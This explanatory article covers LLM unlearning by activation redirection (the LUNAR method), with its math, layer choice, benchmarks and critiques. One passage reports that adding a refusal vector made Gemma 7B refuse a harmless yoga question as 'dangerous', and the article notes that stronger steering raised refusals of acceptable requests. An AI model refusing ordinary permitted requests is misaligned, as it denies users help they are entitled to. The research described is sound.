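# Unlearning by activation redirection: moving a language model's internal response to forgotten data towards states of "I cannot answer"

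## Background: unlearning, activations and steering

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data. Activation redirection is a recent way to do this in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. As such a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which differ depending on whether it is about to answer or decline. Activation redirection shifts the activations on unwanted subjects towards those typical of "I cannot answer that", with the aim of leaving all other activations unchanged. The central method in this literature is LUNAR, which Shen, Qiu and colleagues presented in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025).

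### Why a model should forget, and why developers do not simply retrain it

Language models memorise some of the text they train on. As a result, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a model may output somebody's social security number or a passage from a Harry Potter novel, and an assistant for biologists could help a user past an obstacle in building a biological weapon. They also cite privacy laws in the European Union and California that establish a "right to be forgotten", which they interpret as covering information in training samples.

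Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about it. They expect most deletion requests to concern rare documents of this kind. It is hard to define forgetting for a former president or a pop star, whose name appears throughout the training corpus. Requests about private people concern individual facts, which are difficult to unlearn because the facts to delete look almost exactly like the facts to keep, as one person's birthplace has the same form as another's.

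In principle, the best way to make a model forget documents is to delete them from the training data and train again from the beginning, since the new model will never have seen them. But training a large model is expensive, and a developer who receives a series of deletion requests would have to retrain for each one. Maini and colleagues therefore require that the work of unlearning grow only in proportion to the amount of material to forget.

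Unlearning divides the full training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, whose knowledge the model should no longer show, and a retain set $D_r$, on which it should behave as before. The retrained model is what developers would get by training on $D_r$ alone. Perfect unlearning would make the original model indistinguishable from the retrained model. As Shen and colleagues note, this is usually impossible to measure directly, so researchers compare how the two models perform on chosen questions.

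The comparison needs a retrained model, but researchers want to avoid the expense of retraining. Most experiments therefore use invented facts. Researchers fine-tune a finished model (train it a little further) on facts about people or companies that do not exist. To make the retrained model, they fine-tune the same starting model on only the retained facts, which takes little compute. This setup is less realistic, because a model may not store a fact from a short round of fine-tuning in the same way as one from its original training.

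### Earlier methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent makes the text less probable instead, and *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed applying it to the text to be forgotten by negating the training objective. Nothing limits how far this process can go, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

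Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimisation (NPO) as an alternative to gradient ascent. It also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but its updates shrink as an answer becomes much less likely than it was under the original model. On the TOFU benchmark, NPO produced more sensible text than gradient ascent, and they report the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the training data.

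Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Researchers adapted it for unlearning by making a variant of "I don't know" the preferred answer to each forget-set question and the true answer the rejected one.

NPO's stability seems to come with weaker forgetting, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did. Both methods specify only what the model should stop saying, not what it should say instead. According to *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), such untargeted training aims at unpredictable behaviour that may include made-up answers. Preference training on "I don't know" specifies a replacement in words, while activation redirection specifies one as a state inside the network.

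### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with seven billion parameters. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each vector separately.

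Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$; leaving out some normalisation steps, the layer computes

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

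Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so if an intervention changes an MLP block's output by a vector $r$, the residual stream just after that block also changes by exactly $r$. Every later layer then receives the shifted vector, but the effect on their outputs is much harder to predict.

The MLP block multiplies the incoming vector by one or more matrices to get a longer vector, then applies a nonlinear function. It multiplies the result, $h$, by a last matrix $W$, the down-projection, to bring it back to the size of the residual stream. Nothing nonlinear comes after this, so the block's output is $a = hW$, and one can use linear regression to look for a new $W$ that gives different outputs for certain inputs. LUNAR changes only $W$, usually in a single layer. Shen and colleagues also chose this matrix because earlier research had found that MLP blocks play a central part in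 storing facts.

### Directions and steering vectors

An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Its individual numbers seldom mean anything a person could name, but directions in the space may. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction, so that the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis does not imply that every concept has exactly one direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, cite studies that found such directions for truth, humour, sentiment, topic and the language of a text. The idea remains a hypothesis, but it has held up well enough for researchers to build methods on it.

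The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Take a group of prompts $P$ that show some property and a group $N$ that lack it. Run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average within each group and subtract:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a^{(l)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a^{(l)}(x).$$

For example, if activations have two dimensions and those in $P$ average $(3, 1)$ while those in $N$ average $(1, 1)$, then $r = (2, 0)$. The second coordinate varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels in the subtraction. Adding $r$ to a new activation $(0.5, 2)$ gives $(2.5, 2)$, which moves it in the direction of the property and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

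Adding $r$ to a model's activations while it runs can change the model's behaviour, and $r$ is then called a steering vector. It is often scaled by a multiplier $\alpha$ that sets the strength, $a' = a + \alpha r$. Every activation is shifted by the same amount, whether or not the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) considers this a major limitation, because the multiplier alone does not determine how the steered model will behave.

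Subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the groups, including unintended ones. If all the prompts in $P$ were longer, $r$ would partly represent length. Researchers have therefore used contrastive pairs, which are prompts chosen to differ in one property and as little else as possible. Early work used a single pair. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of varied pairs, which reduces the noise from any one pair. Shen and colleagues dispute that the groups need to contrast at all.

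Researchers choose the layer and token position by trial and error. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a typical procedure, used on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It records the last token's activation at every layer, because attention lets that token carry information from the whole prompt. The subtraction gives one refusal vector per layer. Each vector is then injected at its own layer, one layer at a time, to find where steering works.

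### A direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues studied how models represent this refusal internally, and their findings made it possible to redirect other activations towards refusal.

They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they collected activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two means at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. This gave them one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the vector that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model's behaviour least.

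Arditi and colleagues then added that vector to the activations at the layer it came from, at all token positions, while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. This made the models refuse requests they normally answer. Arditi and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs refusal in each model they studied.

In one example, Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, was asked for three benefits of yoga. With the vector added, it replied that it was unable to provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector came from harmful prompts, and the reply gave a reason that suits them. This is a warning for unlearning, because a model that has forgotten a contract should say that it lacks the information, not that the contract is dangerous. The experiment's main measure could not detect this problem, because it counted any answer that contained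 a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal.

Later research found many directions that affect refusal, not just one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They searched for directions that met several criteria, including that adding more of the direction should make refusal more likely. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all combinations $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n$ of some basis vectors $b_i$, with weights $\lambda_i$ that are not negative and not all zero. Every direction in the cone affects refusal. They also looked for directions that work independently of one another. Directions at right angles can still interact, because a change along one can affect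 another in later layers, so they applied a stricter test, which some directions passed. Their directions also induced refusal on harmless requests more effectively than the difference of means did.

Comparing harmful and harmless prompts may also have mixed harmfulness with refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness, read off at the instruction itself, from a direction for refusal, read off just after it. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it. That fits the yoga example, where a push towards refusal seems to have also produced a judgement of harm.

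In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the follow-up closest to unlearning, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. These went beyond safety to include responses to requests that are too incomplete to answer or that ask for something the model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals for lack of ability or information formed another.

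The vectors differed far more in their geometry than in their effect when added. On a test set of 200 prompts, all 11 directions raised refusal along nearly the same curve, but the manner of refusal varied, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues compare the whole set to a single control knob.

Much of this is encouraging for methods that redirect activations towards refusal. Such a method needs only one workable direction, and having several to choose from offers some control over how the refusal sounds. But in the same results, stronger steering increased refusal of acceptable requests as well as unacceptable ones. A refusal vector does not distinguish the questions it should apply to from the rest, so an unlearning method has to add that selectivity. LUNAR does so by training the model to shift its activations on the forget set only.

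### The two benchmarks: TOFU and PISTOL

Most experiments on activation redirection use invented facts from one of two collections. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies. In a first draft with 50 authors, most had birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and the words "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers" kept recurring in the book titles, so a model could have guessed some of the answers from these patterns. For the final version, Maini and colleagues chose the birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and words for the titles in advance.

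A TOFU experiment fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The test covers the forgotten authors, the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world, to detect damage to knowledge less and less related to the forgotten authors. TOFU also measures forget quality, a statistical comparison of the unlearned model with the retrained model.

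In *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) object that each author in the TOFU dataset is unconnected to the others, while real facts are linked. A deal between two companies, for example, is a fact about both. The researchers therefore built their dataset, PISTOL, from contracts. The sample that later work mostly uses has 20 contracts with 20 questions each. Each contract covers either a sale between two companies or a company's employment of a person. The names are made of random letters, such as Empblq LLC and Jkeq Cyfz, and no language model wrote any of the content. The answers are short and exact, often a single name, date or address. The same two researchers lead the PISTOL and LUNAR papers, so LUNAR's strongest results come from a benchmark that its own developers designed.

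The PISTOL and LUNAR papers both score answers with ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the model's answer, in any order. If the reference is "442 Rcvvyy Boulevard" and the model answers "442 Elm Boulevard", two of the three reference words match, so the score is about 0.67. Good unlearning brings the score near 0 on the forget set and keeps it near 1 on the retain set. LUNAR's Deviation Score combines the two scores.

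With this measure, Qiu and colleagues showed that data with more connections is harder to unlearn. They used gradient ascent to try to make Llama 2 7B forget a contract between two companies, one of which had signed eight contracts and the other seven. The score on the forget set was still 0.52 afterwards. For a contract whose parties had fewer other dealings, it fell to 0.27. The gap was smaller in the two other models they tried, but in the same direction.

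A wrong answer can score well on ROUGE-1, as the boulevard example shows, and long reference answers make this problem worse. If the reference is "Jane Doe was born in Lisbon" and the model replies "I cannot tell where Jane Doe was born", the reply contains four of the six reference words and scores 0.67, although it doesn't reveal the birthplace. TOFU's answers are full sentences like this one, and its own metric, ROUGE-L recall, which also takes word order into account, would give the same score. Shen and colleagues therefore regard PISTOL as the clearer test. They argue that LUNAR's errors on TOFU look larger than they are, because a refusal that mentions the subject of the question repeats words from the answer.

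## How redirection works, step by step

LUNAR needs a trained chat model, a forget set, a retain set, and a reference set of prompts that the model already declines to answer. It computes one vector from these inputs, picks one layer of the model, and retrains one matrix in that layer. The finished model has the same architecture and number of weights as before and needs no extra code when it runs.

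### Computing the unlearning vector

For the reference set, Shen and colleagues use either harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist. Both kinds of prompt lead the model to reply that it cannot answer. The researchers run the model on the reference set $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and on the forget set $D_f$, average the activations $a^{(l)}(x)$ at layer $l$ within each set, and subtract:

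$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{ref}}} a^{(l)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a^{(l)}(x).$$

They call $r$ the unlearning vector. It is calculated in the same way as an ordinary steering vector, but the two sets differ in topic and wording as well as in how the model responds, so $r$ contains all these differences. It is also specific to one forget set, so a developer who later has to remove another contract computes a new vector.

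Every token in the forget set then gets a new target activation, which is its old activation plus the vector:

$$a'^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + r^{(l)}.$$

All forget-set activations move by the same vector $r$, so their average lands exactly on the reference average and the distances between them stay the same. Suppose two forget-set activations are $(4, 1)$ and $(6, 1)$ and the reference average is $(1, 5)$. The forget-set average is $(5, 1)$, so $r = (-4, 4)$, and the two activations move to $(0, 5)$ and $(2, 5)$, still two units apart. The differences between questions at this layer remain after the shift, which may be why LUNAR's refusals can name the contract or author that the user asked about.

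The activation $a$ is the output of the layer's MLP block, which is added to the residual stream. Redirection therefore changes only what this block adds and leaves what earlier layers added in place. Suppose the stream entering the block averages $(10, 0)$ on the forget set and $(2, 6)$ on the reference set, and the block adds $(5, 1)$ and $(1, 5)$ respectively. The totals are $(15, 1)$ and $(3, 11)$. After redirection the block adds $(1, 5)$ on the forget set too, so the total there becomes $(11, 5)$, which is closer to the reference total but still far from it. The later layers have to turn this partial shift into a refusal.

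### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own unlearning vector, and some work better than others. Shen and colleagues expected the middle layers to work best, because earlier research had found that activations there represent more abstract properties of the text. To choose the exact layer, they compared the replies that redirection produced at different layers.

A good reply has to say that the model cannot answer and give the right reason. One existing measure of refusal counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but it may miss whether the rest of the reply makes sense. Another common measure is the probability that the reply starts with "I", but raising that probability can produce gibberish made up of repeated "I"s.

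They instead use a sentence-embedding model, which converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The first score, $s_1$, is the cosine similarity between the model's reply and a desired reply, such as an apology for not having access to the information. The second, $s_2$, is the similarity between the reply and reasons that have nothing to do with unlearning, such as danger or unethical content. They choose the layer with the largest difference:

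$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l} \big( s_1^{(l)} - s_2^{(l)} \big).$$

The second score penalises refusals that cite danger, like the one in the yoga example. If a layer produces such replies with $s_1 = 0.7$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, its total is 0.2. A layer whose refusals are less typical but don't mention danger, with $s_1 = 0.6$ and $s_2 = 0.1$, has a total of 0.5 and is chosen over the first.

Shen and colleagues chose these layers:

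| Model | Chosen layer | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 32 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 28 |
| Qwen2 7B | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 28 |

All five are between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, so "middle layers" is a fair description, though slightly loose for Qwen2.

$s_1$ is almost the same calculation as the control score, on which LUNAR does better than every other method in the paper's main results. One of LUNAR's settings is therefore tuned to nearly the same measure used to evaluate it. For the other methods, Shen and colleagues tuned the learning rate to lower ROUGE-1 on the forget set while keeping it above about 0.8 on the retain set, without regard to the control score. Some of LUNAR's advantage on the control score may come from this difference in tuning.

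LUNAR uses the same chosen layer for every item in the forget set. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer suits every item, based on an experiment with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned one version on all the TOFU authors and the other, the retrained model, on all but the 10 authors to be forgotten. Both models received the same question about a forgotten author and the same beginning of its answer. The researchers then copied the last token's vector at one layer from the first model into the second, and ran the second model's remaining layers.

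The retrained model predicted the next token of the answer correctly 61% of the time without the copied vector and 100% of the time with it. It presumably reached 61% because many tokens in a sentence are easy to guess from the ones before. The retrained model had not been trained on these authors, so the extra information must have come from the copied vector. The first model's vector at that layer therefore already determined the next token, and the remaining layers only had to convert it into an output. For each token, Kim and colleagues then looked for the earliest layer at which copying worked and continued to work at every later layer. This layer varied widely between tokens.

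At any fixed layer, then, the residual stream will already contain some of the answers but not others. LUNAR can still make the model refuse when the answer is already in the stream, because it adds a push towards refusal that can change the reply. But the answer may still be inside the model afterwards.

### Training the down-projection

LUNAR makes the shift selective by retraining the down-projection of the chosen layer. Write $W_0$ for the original matrix and $W$ for the new one, so that an input $h$ used to give the output $a = hW_0$. The new output should be $a + r$ for tokens from the forget set and $a$ for tokens from the retain set. The loss is the average distance from these targets:

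$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\lVert hW - (a + r)\big\rVert_2 \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\lVert hW - a\big\rVert_2.$$

LUNAR's loss compares vectors at the output of the matrix being trained, so training never has to run the later layers. Gradient ascent and preference training instead start from the probability of certain words at the end of the network and send corrections back through all the layers.

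The inputs $h$ also stay the same throughout training, because they depend only on the text and on weights before $W$, which LUNAR doesn't change. One can therefore run the model once, store $h$ and the target for each token, and then train $W$ separately from the rest of the model. When LUNAR edits several layers, as Shen and colleagues also try, the stored inputs are no longer exact, because changing the first matrix changes the inputs to the next.

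Training uses every item in the forget set and an equal number sampled from the retain set. Shen and colleagues describe the sampling as a practical choice, since the retain set is usually much larger. If the forget set is one PISTOL contract, which has 20 question-answer pairs, training uses 20 of the 380 retained pairs. The other 360 do not directly affect the new matrix.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is far higher for LUNAR than for the other methods. On Llama 2 7B, LUNAR uses $10^{-2}$, while gradient ascent, DPO and NPO use between $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. LUNAR makes a large change to one matrix, whereas the other methods make small changes to many weights. Shen and colleagues report that the other methods are very sensitive to the learning rate. Too low a rate leaves the forget set almost intact, and too high a rate destroys the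 model's retained knowledge. LUNAR's rate also varied between models, from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$.

### What the trained matrix does

Shen and colleagues do not write out the change from $W_0$ to $W$, but it follows from their objective and shows how the method tells forgotten from retained text. Stack the inputs $h$ for all training tokens, from both sets, as the rows of a matrix $H$. Let $\mathbf{1}_f$ be a column with a 1 for each token from the forget set and a 0 for each token from the retain set. The targets are then the old outputs, $HW_0$, plus the unlearning vector in the forget-set rows:

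$$A = HW_0 + \mathbf{1}_f\, r^\top.$$

The least-squares solution is the matrix $W$ that minimises the sum of squared differences between $HW$ and $A$. If $H^\top H$ has an inverse, the standard formula gives

$$\widehat{W} = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top A = W_0 + u\,r^\top, \qquad u = (H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top \mathbf{1}_f.$$

The first term reduces to $W_0$ because $(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top H$ is the identity matrix. For any input $h$, the new output is therefore

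$$h\widehat{W} = hW_0 + (h \cdot u)\, r^\top.$$

The formula for $u$ is an ordinary linear regression, fitted to predict 1 for forget-set tokens and 0 for retain-set tokens, and $h \cdot u$ is its prediction for a given token. LUNAR's edit thus acts as a linear detector of forget-set tokens. It keeps the original matrix and adds the unlearning vector $r$, multiplied by this prediction, to the matrix's output.

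The edit has rank one, so it can only move outputs along the direction of $r$. LUNAR trains on a loss that uses plain distances instead of squared ones, but the best edit still moves outputs only along $r$, because any change at right angles to $r$ would take them further from their targets. The detector $u$ can differ between the two losses, because plain distances give less weight to tokens that fit badly.

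Steering could produce results identical to this edit's without changing the weights. A program would compute $h \cdot u$ for each token as the model runs and add that multiple of $r$ to the block's output. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) derives a similar equivalence, in which a linear change to the activations just before a matrix equals a low-rank change to the matrix. It adds that the equivalence fails if a gate turns the intervention on for only some inputs, because a fixed matrix cannot reproduce that dependence on the input.

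LUNAR scales the unlearning vector by each token's score, without such a gate. A token with a score of 0.3 gets 30% of the vector, a token with a score of 2 gets twice the vector, and a token with a negative score moves away from refusal. The effect on the reply depends on the later layers.

The detector cannot distinguish forgotten contracts from retained ones until a question reaches the first company name. PISTOL uses the same questions for many contracts, and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The words "What was the effective date of the contract between" therefore produce exactly the same inputs for a forgotten contract as for a retained one, and the detector must give identical inputs the same score. If training includes these tokens, least squares gives them a score equal to the share that comes from the forget set, which is about one half when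 the two sets are the same size.

### A worked example

Suppose the down-projection has two-dimensional inputs and outputs. There is one forget-set token with input $(1, 1)$ and one retain-set token with input $(1, 0)$. The original matrix has rows $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$, and the reference set's average output is $(1, 5)$.

The original output for the forget-set token is $1 \cdot (3, 1) + 1 \cdot (2, 0) = (5, 1)$. For the retain-set token, it is $(3, 1)$. The unlearning vector is the reference average minus the forget-set average:

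$$r = (1, 5) - (5, 1) = (-4, 4).$$

For the detector,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^\top H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (H^\top H)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^\top \mathbf{1}_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so $u = (0, 1)$. The first coordinate is the same for both tokens and says nothing about which set a token belongs to, so the detector ignores it and reads only the second. The new matrix is

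$$\widehat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The forget-set output moves from $(5, 1)$ to $(1, 5)$, the reference average, while the retain-set output stays at $(3, 1)$.

A new token with input $(1, 0.5)$, halfway between the two, had output $(4, 1)$ and now has output $(2, 3)$. It has moved by $(-2, 2)$, half of the unlearning vector. The detector responds the same way whether the token comes from a rephrased question about the forgotten contract or from a question about a similar contract that the model should still know. The shift is useful in the first case, although it may be too weak to cause a refusal, but it does damage in the second.

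Which inputs count as similar depends on the sampled retain items. If the retain-set token had the input $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the detector would be $u = (1, 0)$ and the token at $(1, 0.5)$ would get the whole unlearning vector. With a small retain sample, the detector may therefore rely on a feature that separates the forgotten contract from the sampled ones but also occurs in contracts outside the sample.

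### The closed-form solution

Shen and colleagues also give a formula for the optimal matrix and argue that its existence guarantees that LUNAR's training converges. In practice, the formula would not produce the matrix they train.

The inverse of $H^\top H$ exists only if the columns of $H$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many rows as columns. $H$ has one row per training token and one column per input dimension, which means 11,008 columns for Llama 2 7B. One forgotten PISTOL contract and an equal number of retained items give 40 question-answer pairs, which would have to average more than 275 tokens each to supply enough rows. They are far shorter, so $H^\top H$ has no inverse and infinitely many matrices fit the training data equally well.

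The paper's appendix allows for this case. It adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ to the objective, a standard technique known as ridge regression. For any positive $\lambda$, there is then exactly one solution:

$$\widehat{W} = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top A.$$

But this penalty pulls $W$ towards zero instead of towards $W_0$. Consider a direction $v$ that none of the training inputs covers, so that $Hv = 0$. Then $(H^\top H + \lambda I)v = \lambda v$, and therefore

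$$v^\top \widehat{W} = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, v^\top H^\top A = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,(Hv)^\top A = 0.$$

The new matrix maps every such direction to zero, however small $\lambda$ is, so it loses whatever $W_0$ did there. With 2,000 training tokens, this would happen in at least 9,008 of the 11,008 dimensions. The matrix would fit the training data almost perfectly but could still badly damage the model on ordinary text, which also uses those dimensions.

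The small example shows the same thing without the retain-set token. The only training input is then $(1, 1)$, with the target $(1, 5)$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the ridge formula gives a matrix whose rows are both $(0.5, 2.5)$. This matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to its target, but it maps $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to the training input, to $(0, 0)$. The old matrix mapped $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$.

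A penalty on the change, $\lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$, solves the problem. The solution becomes

$$\widehat{W} = W_0 + (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top \mathbf{1}_f\, r^\top,$$

which has the same form as before, the old matrix plus a detector times the unlearning vector. The output for $(1, -1)$ stays at $(1, 1)$. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) avoids the difficulty in a similar way. Its method, ROCR, also edits a down-projection to redirect a concept, but it computes a change $\Delta$ and adds it to the old matrix, $\widehat{W} = W + \Delta$.

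Gradient descent that starts from $W_0$ needs no penalty, because each step changes $W$ by a combination of the training inputs and so does not alter how $W$ acts on directions that those inputs do not cover. Plain gradient descent on the squared loss approaches the matrix closest to $W_0$ among those that fit the data. This is only approximately true for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately. LUNAR trains its matrix by descent from the original weights, so the flaw in the formula does not affect its experiments.

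Shen and colleagues give a different reason for preferring gradient descent, namely that inverting a matrix with $p$ rows takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. For Llama 2 7B that is about 1.3 trillion. But the model needs about 13 billion operations to process one token, so the computation is not much of an obstacle at this size, since it is about the same as running the model on a hundred tokens.

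The appendix proves that gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest possible loss, and that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The proof relies on the squared loss being convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest loss, and on its gradient changing at a bounded rate. It covers only the regression in one layer, while whether the model then refuses depends on the nonlinear layers above.

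A low training loss is also weak evidence because a linear detector with 11,008 adjustable numbers can split only 2,000 examples into almost any two groups, even random ones, as long as no two identical inputs carry different labels. It will separate the training tokens whether or not the model represents the forgotten contract distinctively. Only tests on other text, such as rephrased questions about the forgotten contract and retained items that training did not sample, can show whether the detector has found something general.

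### The cost of the edit

Shen and colleagues state that restricting the edit to one matrix makes unlearning 20 times more efficient than unlearning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. The down-projection of Llama 2 7B has about 45 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has about 121,000.

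The estimate assumes rank 8 and 20 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. It counts two operations per weight for running a token through the model and six per trained weight for training. For Llama 2 7B, a forward pass takes about 13 billion operations per token. Ordinary LoRA training repeats this pass in every epoch, for a total of about 260 billion. LUNAR runs the full model only once, to record the activations, and then trains on the stored vectors. With a rank-8 correction, the 20 epochs of training add 15 million operations per token, so ordinary LoRA training takes almost exactly 20 times as many operations as LUNAR.

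The saving is about equal to the number of epochs, so 5 epochs would give about a fivefold saving. It also depends on training a LoRA correction to the down-projection. By the same arithmetic, training all 45 million weights of the matrix instead adds about 5 billion operations per token and reduces the saving to about 14-fold.

The 20-fold estimate leaves out the work of sending corrections back through the frozen layers, which ordinary LoRA training has to do, so it understates LUNAR's advantage. But it may also overstate the advantage, because the paper's formula counts one forward pass for each layer sampled in the search for a layer, and the estimate seems to assume only one. Trying all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B would take 32 passes, more than the 20 that the estimate counts for LoRA. A developer who keeps the same layer for later deletion requests has to search only once.

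The edit is a detector times a vector, so it has rank one. A rank-8 LoRA correction has more than enough capacity to represent it, which suggests that LoRA should do nearly as well as training the whole matrix. The results on PISTOL are consistent with this, as the LoRA version had a better Deviation Score on two of five models and a worse one on three. Memory use is also low because the last stage needs only one matrix and its stored inputs. Shen and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single Nvidia H100 GPU.

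### The effect on later layers

To see how far the change spreads, Shen and colleagues compared the activations of Llama 2 7B before and after unlearning. They report the average distance between the two at each layer:

| Layer | Change on the forget set | Change on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 18 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 19 (edited) | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
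| 26 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| 32 (last) | 0.052 | 0.001 |

The distances before layer 19 are zero because the edit cannot affect earlier layers. At layer 19, the forget-set activations move and the retain-set activations do not, as the training objective requires. The researchers emphasise this sudden step, but the distance on the forget set grows about fivefold between layer 19 and the end of the network, so most of the final difference arises in layers that LUNAR did not change. Some of that growth may occur because transformer activations tend to get larger from layer to layer, which the table does not correct for. The rest would be consistent with later layers amplifying a small change at layer 19 as they turn it into a refusal.

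On the retain set, the average distance at the last layer is about one fiftieth of that on the forget set, but the activations for a few retained questions could still have moved a lot. On PISTOL, the same model's answers to retained questions got somewhat worse after unlearning.

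## What a model that has forgotten should say

Suppose a Llama 2 7B model has learned the PISTOL contracts and should forget the one between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, which took effect on 06-02-1998. After unlearning with NPO, the model gives the date as 05-09-2019. After unlearning with LUNAR, it replies that it cannot determine the contract's effective date. Neither reply contains the real date, and researchers disagree about which is better.

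Maini and colleagues say the ultimate goal of unlearning is to make the model indistinguishable from the retrained model. Under this retraining standard, a model should guess wrongly and fluently if the retrained model would. Shen and colleagues think the model should say it lacks the information, in a reply that fits the question. This could be called the ignorance standard. Their example to follow is the original Llama 2 7B chat model, which, before it was trained on any contracts, answered the same question by saying that it had no access to specific information about that contract.

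Shen and colleagues also describe the retrained model as saying that it cannot answer, which would make the two standards agree, but their results contradict this. The control score measures how closely replies resemble statements of inability. On PISTOL with Llama 2 7B, it is 0.355 for the retrained model and 0.677 for LUNAR. Gradient ascent and NPO, which tend to produce made-up answers, score 0.353 and 0.352. The retrained model therefore seems to guess too, probably because it was trained on 380 questions about contracts that all had a definite answer.

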